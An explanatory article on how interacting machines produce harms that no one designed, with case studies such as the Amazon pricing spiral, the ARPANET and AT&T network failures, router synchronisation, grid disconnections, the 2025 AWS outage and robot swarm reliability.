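# Emergent behaviour in interacting robots and communicating machines as a source of social harm

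## How machines that interact can cause harm nobody designed

Emergent behaviour in a group of machines is a pattern that arises from how the machines act on one another and that nobody programmed into any one of them. Examples include a price that climbs without limit, a network that stops transmitting, and a crowd of robots that block one another in a doorway. The machines can be as simple as a one-line pricing rule. They can also be agents, which are robots or programs that sense their surroundings and act on them without step-by-step human instruction. The newest agents use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to make their decisions.

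Engineers encountered the problem in computer networks in the 1980s, and it has since appeared in robot swarms, road traffic, financial markets and online shops. Much emergent behaviour is harmless, and some is intended. For example, a group of at least 3k + 1 computer clocks can keep a common time even if k of them fail. Emergent behaviour becomes a social harm when it damages people or institutions other than the machines' owners.

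### What "emergent" means

Engineers tend to define emergence loosely. *A Program of Work for Understanding Emergent Behavior in Global Grid Systems* (Dabrowski and Mills, 2006) describes it as coherent system-wide properties that nobody can deduce directly from the behaviour of individual components. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses much the same definition for AI agents. It isn't clear who has to be unable to deduce these properties, or how hard they must have tried.

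The philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) gives a more precise definition in *Weak Emergence*. He considers a system made of parts and a rule that fixes how they change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rule and the outside conditions, "but only by simulation", which means applying the rule step by step to see what results.

Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive in the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. These rules determine whether the R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, will grow forever, but as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run the game. The pattern stabilises after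 1,103 steps, inside a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau adds, more generally, that a full computer can exist inside the Game of Life, so no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever stabilise.

Bedau contrasts this with strong emergence, in which the whole acts on its parts through a causal power greater than the sum of the parts' own powers. He finds that idea close to magic and of little use to science, and it isn't needed to explain harm from machines.

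### Three channels

Machines produce a joint pattern only if they affect one another. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines "machine-oriented communication" in *Unleashing the potential of the Internet of Things* as data communication in which at least one party does not necessarily need human involvement. This definition is too broad for studying harm, because it includes a person adjusting a heating system by phone, and also too narrow, because it leaves out the effects machines have on one another through roads and markets. Here, machine-to-machine communication means signals that machines send and act on without a person in between, either directly or through a shared medium such as a road or market.

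Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, separate messages from what they call stigmergic flows, in which one machine changes the surroundings and another later senses the change. On a busy motorway the blinker and the horn are messages, while the movement of the other cars is stigmergic information. It helps to split the second group once more, which gives three channels:

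- **Direct messages.** One machine addresses data to another. Meaning can still slip on the way, as when the sender reports a temperature in Fahrenheit and the receiver takes it for Celsius.
- **A shared signal.** Many machines read the same published value, such as a price or the time of day, and respond to it. Their responses may change the value.
- **A shared environment.** One machine moves something, blocks a lane or alters a file in the course of its own work, and another machine reacts to the result.

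The way machines interact greatly affects what evidence is left. Messages usually leave a log that an investigator can read, but a price war between two programs leaves only prices, and the programs' owners may not know that the programs are reacting to each other. Kopetz and colleagues use the term "hidden channels" for information flows that the sender is unaware of and that the designers left out of their models. Their example is the electromagnetic emission of a smart card's processor, which attackers have learned to read. They warn that a hidden channel can close a feedback loop, in which a machine's output returns to it as input after others have changed it.

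### A test for emergent harm

A working test needs two conditions:

1. Each machine does what its builders built it to do.
2. The harm disappears when the machines run apart.

Kopetz and colleagues describe a seat reservation system shared by two types of process. Type A locks the payment records and then the seat records, while type B locks them in the opposite order. Any number of processes of the same type can run together without trouble. If the two types run together, a type A process will sooner or later hold the payment records while a type B process holds the seat records. Each then waits for the other to release its lock, and the system halts for good. Programmers call this a deadlock, and it happens without any process malfunctioning.

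A single fault doesn't meet the first condition. If a warehouse robot's brake sticks and the robot runs into a shelf, it isn't doing what it was built to do, and it would have hit the shelf even with no other machines around. An attack usually doesn't meet the condition either, because the intruder makes the machine do something it wasn't built to do.

Instructed harm is harder to exclude. A till that a shop programs to overcharge works as built, but it would also overcharge if it stood alone, so the second condition rules it out. But suppose somebody writes ten thousand programs to flood a website with requests. Each program does what its author built it to do, and one alone does no damage, so the test, read literally, wrongly counts the harm as emergent. The first condition must therefore also require that what the machine was built to do does not include causing the harm or contributing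 to it.

Real events also mix these kinds. In a cascade, for example, a fault in one machine can spread through a hundred others that all work properly. The test then applies to the spread but not to the initial fault. The test is also hard to carry out, because investigators cannot, for instance, switch off half a stock market to see what the other half does alone. They have to rely on a model or a reconstruction from records, and their verdict is no more reliable than that model or reconstruction.

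### Is "emergent" more than "unexpected"?

In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI International, the computer scientist John Rushby doubts that the term "emergence" is very useful and suspects "more glitter than substance". He argues that whether something is emergent depends on our theories. A traffic jam looks emergent until someone adds to the model that fast cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake and have to brake, and then the jam follows from the model. On this view, weak emergence is a name for what we have not yet explained. Rushby thinks failures of this sort are probably just unexpected, but he allows that in sufficiently complicated systems it may be useful to treat them as a separate kind.

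Bedau's original definition already answered the charge that weak emergence is mere ignorance. It concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anybody has found them, and even a calculator far faster than any human would still have to simulate the system. He returned to the charge in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008), arguing that weak emergence is a feature of the causal structure of the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by Wilson (2013) that a definition based on what cannot be derived can only be about knowledge.

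Settling that dispute seems unnecessary for the study of harm. Kopetz and his colleagues call a phenomenon emergent if explaining it takes concepts that do not apply to the isolated parts, whether or not it surprises an observer. Computer scientists have fully understood deadlock since about 1970, yet no single reservation process contains it. The two-part test doesn't depend on surprise either, because running the processes separately gives the same result whether or not the person running them knows why the seat system froze.

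By this test, a behaviour can still be called emergent after it has been explained, which answers one of Rushby's points. His more practical point still stands. He traces these failures to gaps in engineers' knowledge of which requirements will matter, how each component can behave, and how the components interact. Engineers can verify that A and B together deliver one property and that A and C deliver another, then find that C interferes with the interaction between A and B. Rushby says this is why the American aviation regulator certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines. Many of his examples come from Mogul's *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, which lists cases from the history of networks. The test does not show that such gaps are unavoidable. Deadlock was once a mystery, but a programmer who releases software that deadlocks today has made a textbook mistake. Calling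 a harm emergent therefore explains where it came from without settling whether somebody should have foreseen it.

### Kinds of social harm

Later writers sort these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on how the agents go wrong together. Sorting them by how they harm people gives a different list. The examples below are deliberately simple, and most are hypothetical.

- **Injury and damage.** Each car in a line brakes a little harder than the car ahead, and the last one cannot stop in time. Rushby's list of real cases includes the mid-air collision at Überlingen, though people as well as machines took part in that one.
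- **Lost services.** Thousands of home batteries start charging in the minute that electricity becomes cheap, and the local line fails.
- **Overcharging and financial loss.** Two shops' pricing programs keep answering each other's increases, and customers pay more than either shop would have charged alone.
- **Unfair treatment.** One office's program marks a benefit claimant as doubtful, other programs adopt the mark, and the claimant meets refusals everywhere although no authority decided on a blacklist. Darius and colleagues develop a scenario of this family, "implicit social scoring", for social welfare. It is a constructed scenario, and they present it as one.
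- **Corrupted information.** A program publishes a wrong figure, a second program copies it, and the first takes the copy as confirmation.
- **Lost accountability.** Every owner can truthfully say that their own machine worked properly, and the injured person has nobody to hold responsible.

Lost accountability often accompanies one of the other kinds of harm, because each owner will cite the first condition of the test in their own defence. The kinds also differ in speed. Darius and colleagues contrast the sudden blackout of an AI-run power grid with slow erosion, such as the growth of political polarisation through social media. The test is much harder to apply to slow harm, because people, media and ranking programs act on one another for years and nobody can run them separately.

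### The book about flies

In April 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology by Peter Lawrence. Amazon listed fifteen used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, each priced at well over a million dollars. Eisen tracked the prices of the two new copies and worked out the cause. Nearly everything known about the episode comes from his account, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011).

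Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were using automatic pricing. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen's guesses about the reasons are sensible. Profnath probably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Bordeebook probably had none, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to cover the cost of buying the book elsewhere.

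One round consists of both adjustments, so the rules multiply:

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268429

Every round therefore raises both prices by about 26.8 percent. Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) gives both opening prices, $1,730,045.91 for profnath and $2,198,177.95 for bordeebook. Bordeebook's price after n rounds is then

2,198,177.95 × 1.268429ⁿ

and the rules give these figures, to the nearest dollar:

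| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| 1 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
| 2 | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 |
| 5 | $5,680,526 | $7,217,614 |
| 10 | $18,651,741 | $23,698,697 |

The observed peak, on 18 April, was $23,698,655.93. Solving for n gives

n = ln(23,698,655.93 ÷ 2,198,177.95) ÷ ln(1.268429) = 2.3778 ÷ 0.2378 ≈ 10.0

After ten rounds, the formula gives a price within $50 of the real one. *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (January Magazine, 2011), relaying CNN, says Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, and he reported about one round a day, which is consistent with ten rounds. Nobody recorded the price at which the climb began. If bordeebook's price had started near $135, the loop would have run for about 41 rounds, or some six weeks, before anyone in Eisen's laboratory opened the page.

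Prices spiral upward if the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and downward if it is below 1. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, any mark-up by bordeebook of more than about 0.17 percent would have sent prices upward. Other common rules push prices down. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a *Financial Times* report that sellers could have software keep their prices $1 below their rivals'. Two sellers using that rule would drive each other's prices down.

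This famous pricing loop isn't emergent by Bedau's strict standard, because one line of algebra gives the price at any round without a simulation. It does pass the two-part test. Each program followed its rule exactly, and either one would have adjusted its price only once if it had faced a human seller with a fixed price. The example is a good reason to prefer the test to Bedau's definition when the question is harm, since everyone who owns part of a system can miss a pattern that is easy to calculate.

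Each program arguably had a defect of its own, since Eisen remarks that neither had a built-in sanity check on its prices. A ceiling in either program would have ended the climb. But the missing ceilings had no effect until the two pricing rules interacted, and being able to stop the climb by changing one program doesn't show that the cause lay in that program.

The harm was slight, since Eisen reports no sale at these prices and a reader willing to buy a used copy had fifteen to choose from. But the evidence for the mechanism is unusually strong, because the prices were public and the multipliers held to several digits for more than a week. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, the same multiple of profnath's price as before. Under the same rules, the prices would have needed about 51 rounds to return to their peak. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic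 Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up at $237.19 on 23 April. That figure does not fit the old rules, which would have taken bordeebook's price through roughly $171, $217 and $275, so somebody had probably adjusted a price or a rule in the meantime, though evidently not enough to stop the climb.

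## Cascades and synchronisation in networks, 1980–2025

Thirty years before the two pricing programs on Amazon passed a number back and forth, a similar loop disrupted a whole network. On 27 October 1980, almost every node of the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, lost contact with almost every other node for several hours. Rosen, an engineer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, whose control centre looked after the network, explained the cause in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (1981).

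### Three messages that would not die

Each ARPANET node regularly sent out a status update about its lines. Every other node passed the update on if it was newer than the last one from the same sender. Each node numbered its updates from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0, so a higher number didn't always mean a newer update. An update counted as newer, roughly, if its number was at most 32 ahead of the other's, counting from 63 on to 0.

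Failing hardware in or next to node 50 then seems to have dropped bits from the number of one update:

| Number | In binary | Newer than |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 101100 | 40 (4 steps ahead) |
| 40 | 101000 | 8 (32 steps ahead) |
| 8 | 001000 | 44 (28 steps ahead, past 63) |

Each of the three numbers was newer than one of the others. The nodes therefore kept accepting and forwarding all three updates, and had little processing time left for anything else.

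The dropped bits were an ordinary fault, but the endless circulation of bad updates passes both parts of the test for emergent harm. Rosen found that the routing code "was working correctly". His colleagues also restarted several nodes in their own building, and these ran well until they rejoined the network and received the bad updates from their neighbours again. Few investigators of such failures can carry out the second part of the test so directly.

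The engineers found a fix in less than an hour, which was to make every node ignore updates from node 50. Delivering it took several more hours because they could control the nodes only through the network that had failed. They also planned to change the rule so that a number exactly 32 steps ahead no longer counted as newer, which would break the cycle by preventing 40 from replacing 8.

### AT&T, 15 January 1990

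A failure of this kind reached the general public ten years later. AT&T, which carried about two-thirds of American long-distance calls, ran them through 114 large switching computers. The switches exchanged messages about calls over a separate signalling network. Kemp (1990), in *AT&T Crash Statement*, circulated the company's technical account. Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, passed on an interview with Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development. Between them they give this sequence:

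1. At about 2:30 in the afternoon, a switch in New York had a minor hardware problem and began a routine recovery of four to six seconds. It sent its neighbours a message to hold back new calls, and they marked it as out of service.
2. The New York switch recovered and started sending calls again. With the old software, it would first have sent a message to announce its return. A December update had removed that step to save time, so the first call message now served as the announcement.
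3. When that message arrived, a neighbour's signalling processor began to update its record of New York. A flaw in the new software left the processor vulnerable for several seconds. If two call messages arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during that time, they damaged its data.
4. The processor shut down to reset itself. Its duplicate took over, received another closely spaced pair of messages and shut down too, which cut the switch off from the signalling network.
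5. That switch recovered, began sending calls, and set off the same flaw in its own neighbours.

This sequence does not stop on its own, because every recovery can cause further shutdowns and ordinary traffic supplies the closely spaced messages. AT&T's engineers tried their standard procedures without success, then stabilised the network by suspending signalling traffic on the backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the processors. They cleared the last link at 11:30 that night, about nine hours after the shutdowns began.

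The number of lost calls is uncertain. *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (Sims, 1990) reported that customers dialled 148 million calls and that AT&T completed 83 million, which leaves 65 million failures. But AT&T carried only about 80 million calls on a normal day, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), and this was a holiday with less traffic than usual. Many of the 148 million calls were probably redials. Later accounts range from "over 50 million" blocked calls in *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a student paper from 1995, to "some seventy million" in Sterling's *CRASHING THE SYSTEM*. None of these figures measures how many separate conversations failed to take place.

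There's better evidence that the failure hurt people who had no part in running the network. Businesses reported tens of millions of dollars in missed sales. Idelman Telemarketing in Omaha sent about 800 staff home early and estimated its loss at $65,000 to $75,000. AT&T's chairman said the company wasn't liable for such losses but would pay some business customers $20 or $50 for each line that had been out of service. Sims also reported that AT&T's operators at first refused to tell callers how to reach a competitor's network.

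AT&T's failure began with an ordinary bug and spread through interaction. The processors fail the first condition of the test because nobody built them to damage their own data. *All Circuits are Busy Now* traces the flaw to one misplaced "break" statement in a C program. AT&T's engineers reproduced the failure in the laboratory, so this explanation is much more credible than a hacker's claim to reporters that he had been inside the New York switch at the time.

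A safeguard that works well in one machine can spread a fault through many. In this failure, a switch that detected damage shut itself down to avoid passing the problem on, but passed it on when it returned to service. The duplicate processors gave no protection because they ran the same software as the processors they replaced.

In June 1991, more outages hit local telephone companies that used the same type of signalling system. One outage cut off 6.3 million customers in and around Washington for up to eight hours, according to Time. The Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations* reported that federal regulators then proposed that telephone companies report their failures and install safeguards to stop failures from spreading from one part of a network to others.

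### How independent timers fall into step

A network can also develop problems when all its parts are working. Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, studied routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks. Routers regularly send one another messages about which routes are open. In 1988, each router on the local network at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory sent these messages every 120 seconds. Within hours of a restart, all the routers were sending them at the same time, even though each had its own timer.

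The timers affect each other because a router whose timer runs out doesn't reset it until it has prepared and sent its message. If another router's message arrives in the meantime, the router processes that too before resetting the timer.

Suppose that preparing or processing a message takes 0.11 seconds. A router working alone resets its timer 0.11 seconds after the timer runs out. If router B's timer runs out while router A is still busy, each router must handle both A's and B's messages, and both finish 0.22 seconds after A's timer ran out. They then reset their timers at the same moment, so they form a cluster and are likely to be busy at the same time in the next round as well.

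A cluster has a longer cycle than a single router because each member has to process the messages of all the others. In each round, a cluster of *i* routers falls behind the single ones by roughly (*i* − 1) × 0.11 seconds. It therefore drifts through the two-minute cycle, absorbing the single routers it meets and drifting faster as it grows.

Randomness works against this. In the model, each timer runs for 121 seconds, plus or minus a random amount of up to T_r seconds. A router escapes from the cluster if its timer runs out so early that it has finished its own message and reset its timer before any other member's message arrives. With T_c for the processing time, the chance of this in one round is about

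(1 − T_c ÷ 2T_r)^*i*

If T_c is 0.11 seconds and T_r is 0.1 seconds, a pair has about one chance in five of splitting up in each round. A cluster of five has one chance in 54 of losing a member. For a cluster of twenty, the chance is about one in 8.6 million, or about once in 34 years at one round every two minutes.

The change to lockstep is abrupt because a growing cluster absorbs others faster and becomes far less likely to break up. Small clusters form and dissolve, but one that passes a critical size usually grows to include the whole network. The number of routers has a similar threshold. Floyd and Jacobson calculated that, with 0.11 seconds of randomness, the model switches from mostly scattered to mostly synchronised at about nine routers. With 0.3 seconds, it switches at about 22. Adding one router can be enough to synchronise the whole network, so a test on a small network may show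 nothing wrong. Floyd and Jacobson warn that the model explains the sudden change but doesn't predict exactly where it will happen in a real network.

Breaking up clusters takes more randomness than most engineers would guess. When T_r is raised to 1.1 seconds, ten times the processing time, a cluster of twenty has more than a one-in-three chance of losing a member in each round. Floyd and Jacobson found that setting T_r to ten times the processing time breaks clusters up quickly over a wide range of conditions. Their simplest recommendation is to choose each interval at random between half and one and a half times the normal one, or one to three minutes for a two-minute timer.

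Later standards use the same remedy. The 1990s version of the protocol that large networks use to exchange routes requires routers to multiply several of their timers by a random factor between 0.75 and 1, according to the text reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *9.2.3.3 Jitter*.

Synchronisation among routers easily passes the test, because every router follows its instructions and a router without neighbours has nothing to synchronise with. The evidence of harm is much weaker than the evidence for the mechanism. During an audio broadcast over the internet in December 1992, listeners lost between 50 and 85 percent of the sound data for several seconds at a time. The losses came every 30 seconds, which is how often one common type of router sends its updates. But Floyd and Jacobson did not know whether the routers had synchronised, and a single router busy with a large update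 can also drop traffic.

### Mogul's list

By 2006 there were enough cases for the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul, then at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories, to propose studying them as a group. He described emergent behaviour as behaviour that is not easily predictable from the components and, more strictly, as behaviour that nobody can predict by analysis "at any level simpler than that of the system as a whole". Floyd and Jacobson's lockstep fits the first definition better than the second, because it surprised people but a fairly simple model explains it.

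Mogul listed seven patterns. Some of the examples here come from the cases above, and the others are simple illustrations.

| Pattern | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thrashing | Managing the work takes up nearly all the effort, and little of the work gets done | A computer short of memory spends its time moving data to and from its disk |
| Unwanted synchronisation | Activities that should be unrelated in time coincide | Routers send their updates together |
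| Unwanted oscillation | A feedback loop makes the system swing back and forth | Navigation programs send all drivers to the emptier of two roads, then all of them back |
| Deadlock | Each machine waits for another, and none can continue | The two types of process in the seat reservation system |
| Livelock | Machines keep reacting to one another and make no progress | ARPANET nodes forward the same three updates for hours |
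| Phase change | A small change in size or load completely changes the behaviour | One more router tips the network into lockstep |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start lead to very different results | A message sent a millisecond later changes which lines are congested an hour afterwards |

The patterns overlap. AT&T's switches, for instance, oscillated between working and resetting, and the network made little progress while they did.

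Mogul wanted a second catalogue for causes, such as massive scale, decentralised control, unexpected loads and parts that work alone but not together. He thought engineers could use both catalogues to develop ways to detect, diagnose and predict these failures, test for them before release and limit the damage. The plan is plausible because recognising a pattern often lets engineers apply a known remedy. For example, an engineer who recognises unwanted synchronisation can add a random delay without first tracing how each machine influences the others.

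He had no experiments to support it, though, and critics doubted that the category was needed. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a set of student reviews from Brown University, argued that an architect who fails to predict what a program will do has simply built a buggy system. James Tavares, another student, wrote that most of Mogul's examples reminded him of bad designs that somebody should fix.

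Floyd and Jacobson had already given a good answer to this. In their view, a protocol change that cures one instance of synchronisation is usually easy to find, but connected systems tend so strongly to synchronise that the change is likely to make another instance appear. Fixing bugs one at a time works badly if the fixes keep producing new ones. The critics' argument is stronger for AT&T, where fixing one software flaw did cure the problem.

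In *Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby notes a different limit: Mogul's examples mostly concern systems that became slow or unfair, and few failed outright. Unwanted synchronisation can have much more serious effects in a power grid.

### A million car chargers

Power stations have to match demand from second to second. If demand suddenly rises, the generators slow down a little and the frequency of the supply falls. If it falls too far, automatic relays disconnect customers to save the rest of the grid.

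Imagine one million home car chargers of 7 kW each, all set to start when a cheap night rate begins:

1,000,000 × 7 kW = 7 GW

For the generators, a sudden rise in demand is much like the sudden loss of a power station. Britain's grid operator plans for an abrupt loss of about 1.8 GW, so this step would be almost four times as large. Now let each charger wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds:

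7,000 MW ÷ 600 s ≈ 12 MW per second

On average, 1,667 chargers start each second. The number typically varies by about 41 chargers, or 0.3 MW, by chance, so the load rises very smoothly. The generators have ten minutes to adjust to a change that would otherwise have come all at once.

The delay doesn't reduce the final load. After ten minutes the chargers still draw 7 GW, and fifty of them on one street still draw 350 kW. If the local cable can't carry that much, it will overheat with or without the delay. Spreading the charging over the whole night would lower the peak load on the street, but that requires a different kind of control.

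Chargers synchronise more simply than the Berkeley routers did, because they follow the same clock instead of adjusting one another's timers. Floyd and Jacobson list a shared clock as a separate cause of synchronisation. One of their examples is a group of users whose computers fetched the latest weather map from Colorado every hour, on the hour. The charger case still passes the test, since each charger works as built and one charger alone does no harm. But there is no feedback loop until the price depends on demand. Then a low price would switch the chargers on, the extra demand would raise the price, and the higher price would switch them off again.

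The million chargers are a theoretical worst case, because real cars arrive with different amounts of charge and their owners use different tariffs. The British government still legislated before the problem could grow. The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021, most of which took effect in June 2022, require new home and workplace chargers sold in Great Britain to wait by default for a random time of up to 600 seconds before they start charging or change their rate. It must be possible to raise that limit remotely to 1,800 seconds, and the owner can override the delay on any occasion.

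### Data centres that left together

Machines can also disturb a grid by disconnecting from it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid, described one case in a January 2025 incident review. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried several times to reconnect it, in case the fault had cleared. This caused six short voltage dips within 82 seconds.

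Many nearby data centres had backup systems that counted such dips. These systems typically allowed one or two, but after three within a minute they switched the data centre to its own power supply until somebody reconnected it by hand. About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared from the grid almost at once. Frequency and voltage rose, and the grid's operators had to switch off equipment that normally supports voltage.

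The broken surge protector was an ordinary fault, but the mass disconnection passes the test. Retrying was appropriate for the line equipment, since most faults on overhead lines clear by themselves. Each backup system also acted correctly in protecting its computers from an unstable supply. The mass disconnection resulted from combining line equipment that retries with backup systems that count the retries, and from so many data centres using similar settings. Nobody lost power as a result, so this was more a warning than a social harm. If a larger group of data centres disconnected at once, voltage and frequency could rise high enough to disconnect power stations too.

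### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services rents computing power to much of the internet. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, its data centres in northern Virginia began to fail, and services such as Snapchat, Signal and Lloyds Bank had problems for hours. In an account published a few days later, Amazon traced the start of the failure to two copies of the same program.

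The program maintained the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. One part of it drew up plans listing the current addresses, and three independent copies of another part put the plans into effect, so that the work could continue if one copy failed. That night one copy was unusually slow. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, a second copy had put a much newer one in place, which the slow copy overwrote. The second copy then, in a routine clean-up, deleted plans many versions out of date, including the one that had just come into use. DynamoDB's regional address no longer pointed to any internet address, and the program could not repair the fault.

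Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. The outage narrowly passes the test. Each copy carried out its steps in the order its programmers had written, and one copy running alone could not have deleted a plan that another copy was applying. But the check meant to keep old plans out failed, which makes the outage look more like a bug than the Virginia disconnection does. Textbooks have warned about this mistake for decades, as they have about deadlock.

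Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but most services took about fifteen hours to return to normal. While the database was down, the system that manages Amazon's rented servers had lost its regular contact with many of them. When the database came back, this system tried to reconnect to all of them at once. The queue was so long that attempts expired before the system could finish them, and it queued them again. This is thrashing on Mogul's list. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines until the queue cleared, a remedy similar to AT&T's in 1990. Amazon also switched off the address automation worldwide until it could correct the race.

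## Robot swarms and how their failures spread, 2006–2025

A robot swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate by reacting to their neighbours and surroundings, without a central controller. Its designers set out to produce emergent behaviour, which network engineers try to remove. In *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) call an emergent property a bug in a conventional machine but the desired result in a swarm.

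The idea of robot swarms comes from social insects such as ants, which build and forage together although no ant is in charge. Engineers hope robots can do the same. Because the group has no leader, no single breakdown should stop it, and identical robots can take one another's places. Each robot interacts only with the few neighbours in range, so the same program should work for 100 robots or 10,000.

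### Turning back when a neighbour goes silent

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, which a journal published in 2006, describe one set of rules that keeps a swarm together:

1. Each robot drives forward and regularly broadcasts a short-range radio message with its own identity and those of the neighbours it can hear.
2. If robot A stops hearing robot B, A counts how many of its remaining neighbours still hear B.
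3. If that number is no higher than a threshold, usually 2 or 3, A turns round and drives back. Otherwise it carries on.
4. When A's number of connections rises again, A picks a new direction at random.

With a threshold of 2, A continues if three of its neighbours still receive B's signal, because the lost link matters little. If only one does, A is probably leaving the group. The group stays together even on open ground, although no robot has information about its own position or the number of other robots.

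A small addition makes the group travel. While a robot can detect a distant beacon, its threshold becomes infinite, so it turns back whenever it loses any neighbour. The resulting difference in movement between robots that detect the beacon and those that don't carries the swarm towards it. The robots eventually surround the beacon, and this behaviour might one day be used to contain an oil spill.

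### A broken robot as an anchor

Winfield and Nembrini then worked through what would happen to the swarm if one robot, or a few, partly broke down.

| What fails in the robot | Effect on the swarm |
|---|---|
| Motors | The robot stands still but keeps broadcasting, and can hold the swarm in place |
| Radio | The robot wanders off, and the others avoid it |
| Collision sensors | The robot may hit an obstacle or the beacon |
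| Beacon sensor | Almost none |
| Control software | The robot probably drives away, but at worst it stands still and broadcasts |
| Everything | The robot becomes an obstacle, and the others drive round it |

A robot that fails completely does the least harm, because its neighbours no longer receive its signal and leave it behind. If its motors fail but its radio still works, its neighbours continue to treat it as part of the group. They turn back when they are about to lose its signal, and the swarm can come to a halt around it.

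The broken motor is an ordinary fault, but the spread of its effects meets both parts of the test for emergent harm. The healthy robots follow their rules exactly, and any of them would drive away if it ran alone. The group is trapped by the same rule that normally keeps it together.

This was mostly an exercise in reasoning, with some support from simulations. Winfield and Nembrini also tried to express the swarm's reliability in a formula:

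R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

Here N is the number of robots, p₁ is the chance that only a robot's motors fail, and p₆ is the chance that it fails completely. If p₁ is 0.001 and p₆ is 0.1, the most reliable swarm has only three or four robots. This result came with a "clear health warning", which was justified because the formula assumes that one anchored robot always ruins the swarm. In some of the simulations, the pull of the beacon overcame the anchor.

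### Larger swarms can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the idea on ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots made for teaching. The robots sensed one another by infra-red light instead of radio. Each one steered away from close neighbours, and turned towards the middle of the swarm if it hadn't had to avoid another robot for 2.5 seconds. Robots lit by the beacon kept slightly more distance from their neighbours than robots in the shadow of others. This difference moved the swarm towards the beacon, as long as at least five robots worked.

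The researchers disabled some of the robots and measured how long the rest took to leave them behind, with ten runs for each kind of failure.

| Failure | Average time to get away |
|---|---|
| None (estimated time to pass the same point) | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only six runs |

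The times varied by two minutes or more between runs, so the small delay from one dead robot could be chance. The delay from one robot with dead motors is much harder to attribute to chance. Healthy robots sometimes stayed behind with the broken one, circling it.

To estimate reliability, Bjerknes and Winfield treated the swarm as a system of N robots that works as long as at least k of them do:

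R = Σ C(N, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = N

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N, and p is the chance that one robot still works after time t:

p = e^(−t ÷ MTBF)

The reliability formula uses a mean time before failure (MTBF) of eight hours per robot, a figure from an earlier study of 13 robots. For a swarm of ten robots of which at least five must work, it gives a reliability of 99.5 percent after 100 minutes, 92 percent after 200 and 71 percent after 300. At the e-pucks' speed of 12.4 centimetres a minute, the swarm would cover about 37 metres in 300 minutes.

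Adding robots looks like the obvious remedy. In this swarm it makes things worse, for a reason that takes three steps:

1. The swarm's diameter grows with the square root of N, so a larger swarm has further to go before it is clear of a broken robot.
2. Its speed falls with the square root of N.
3. The time it needs to get away therefore grows in proportion to N. The measured 879 seconds for ten robots gives 87.9 seconds per robot.

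Doubling the swarm doubles the time it needs to get away. It also doubles the number of robots that can fail in any given minute. The swarm can therefore expect about four times as many failures during one escape, while the number it can tolerate only doubles. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that it can tolerate the loss of one robot in ten. Putting their values into the formula gives these results:

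| Robots | Time to get away | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4 | 51% |
| 80 | 117 minutes | 8 | 0.5% |

Making individual robots more reliable makes the swarm much more reliable. If the robots' mean time before failure rises from 8 to 24 hours, a swarm of 70 is about as reliable as a swarm of 20 was at 8 hours.

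The exact percentages are not very reliable. The one-in-ten limit comes from trials with ten robots, and the model treats every failure as the worst kind, although the eight-hour figure also includes other faults. The model also applies only to tasks that need several robots at once. If each robot can do the job alone, a stranded one hinders the others much less. Even so, Bjerknes and Winfield's single counterexample is enough to refute the belief that swarms are robust by default.

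### Repairing robots, or bringing them home

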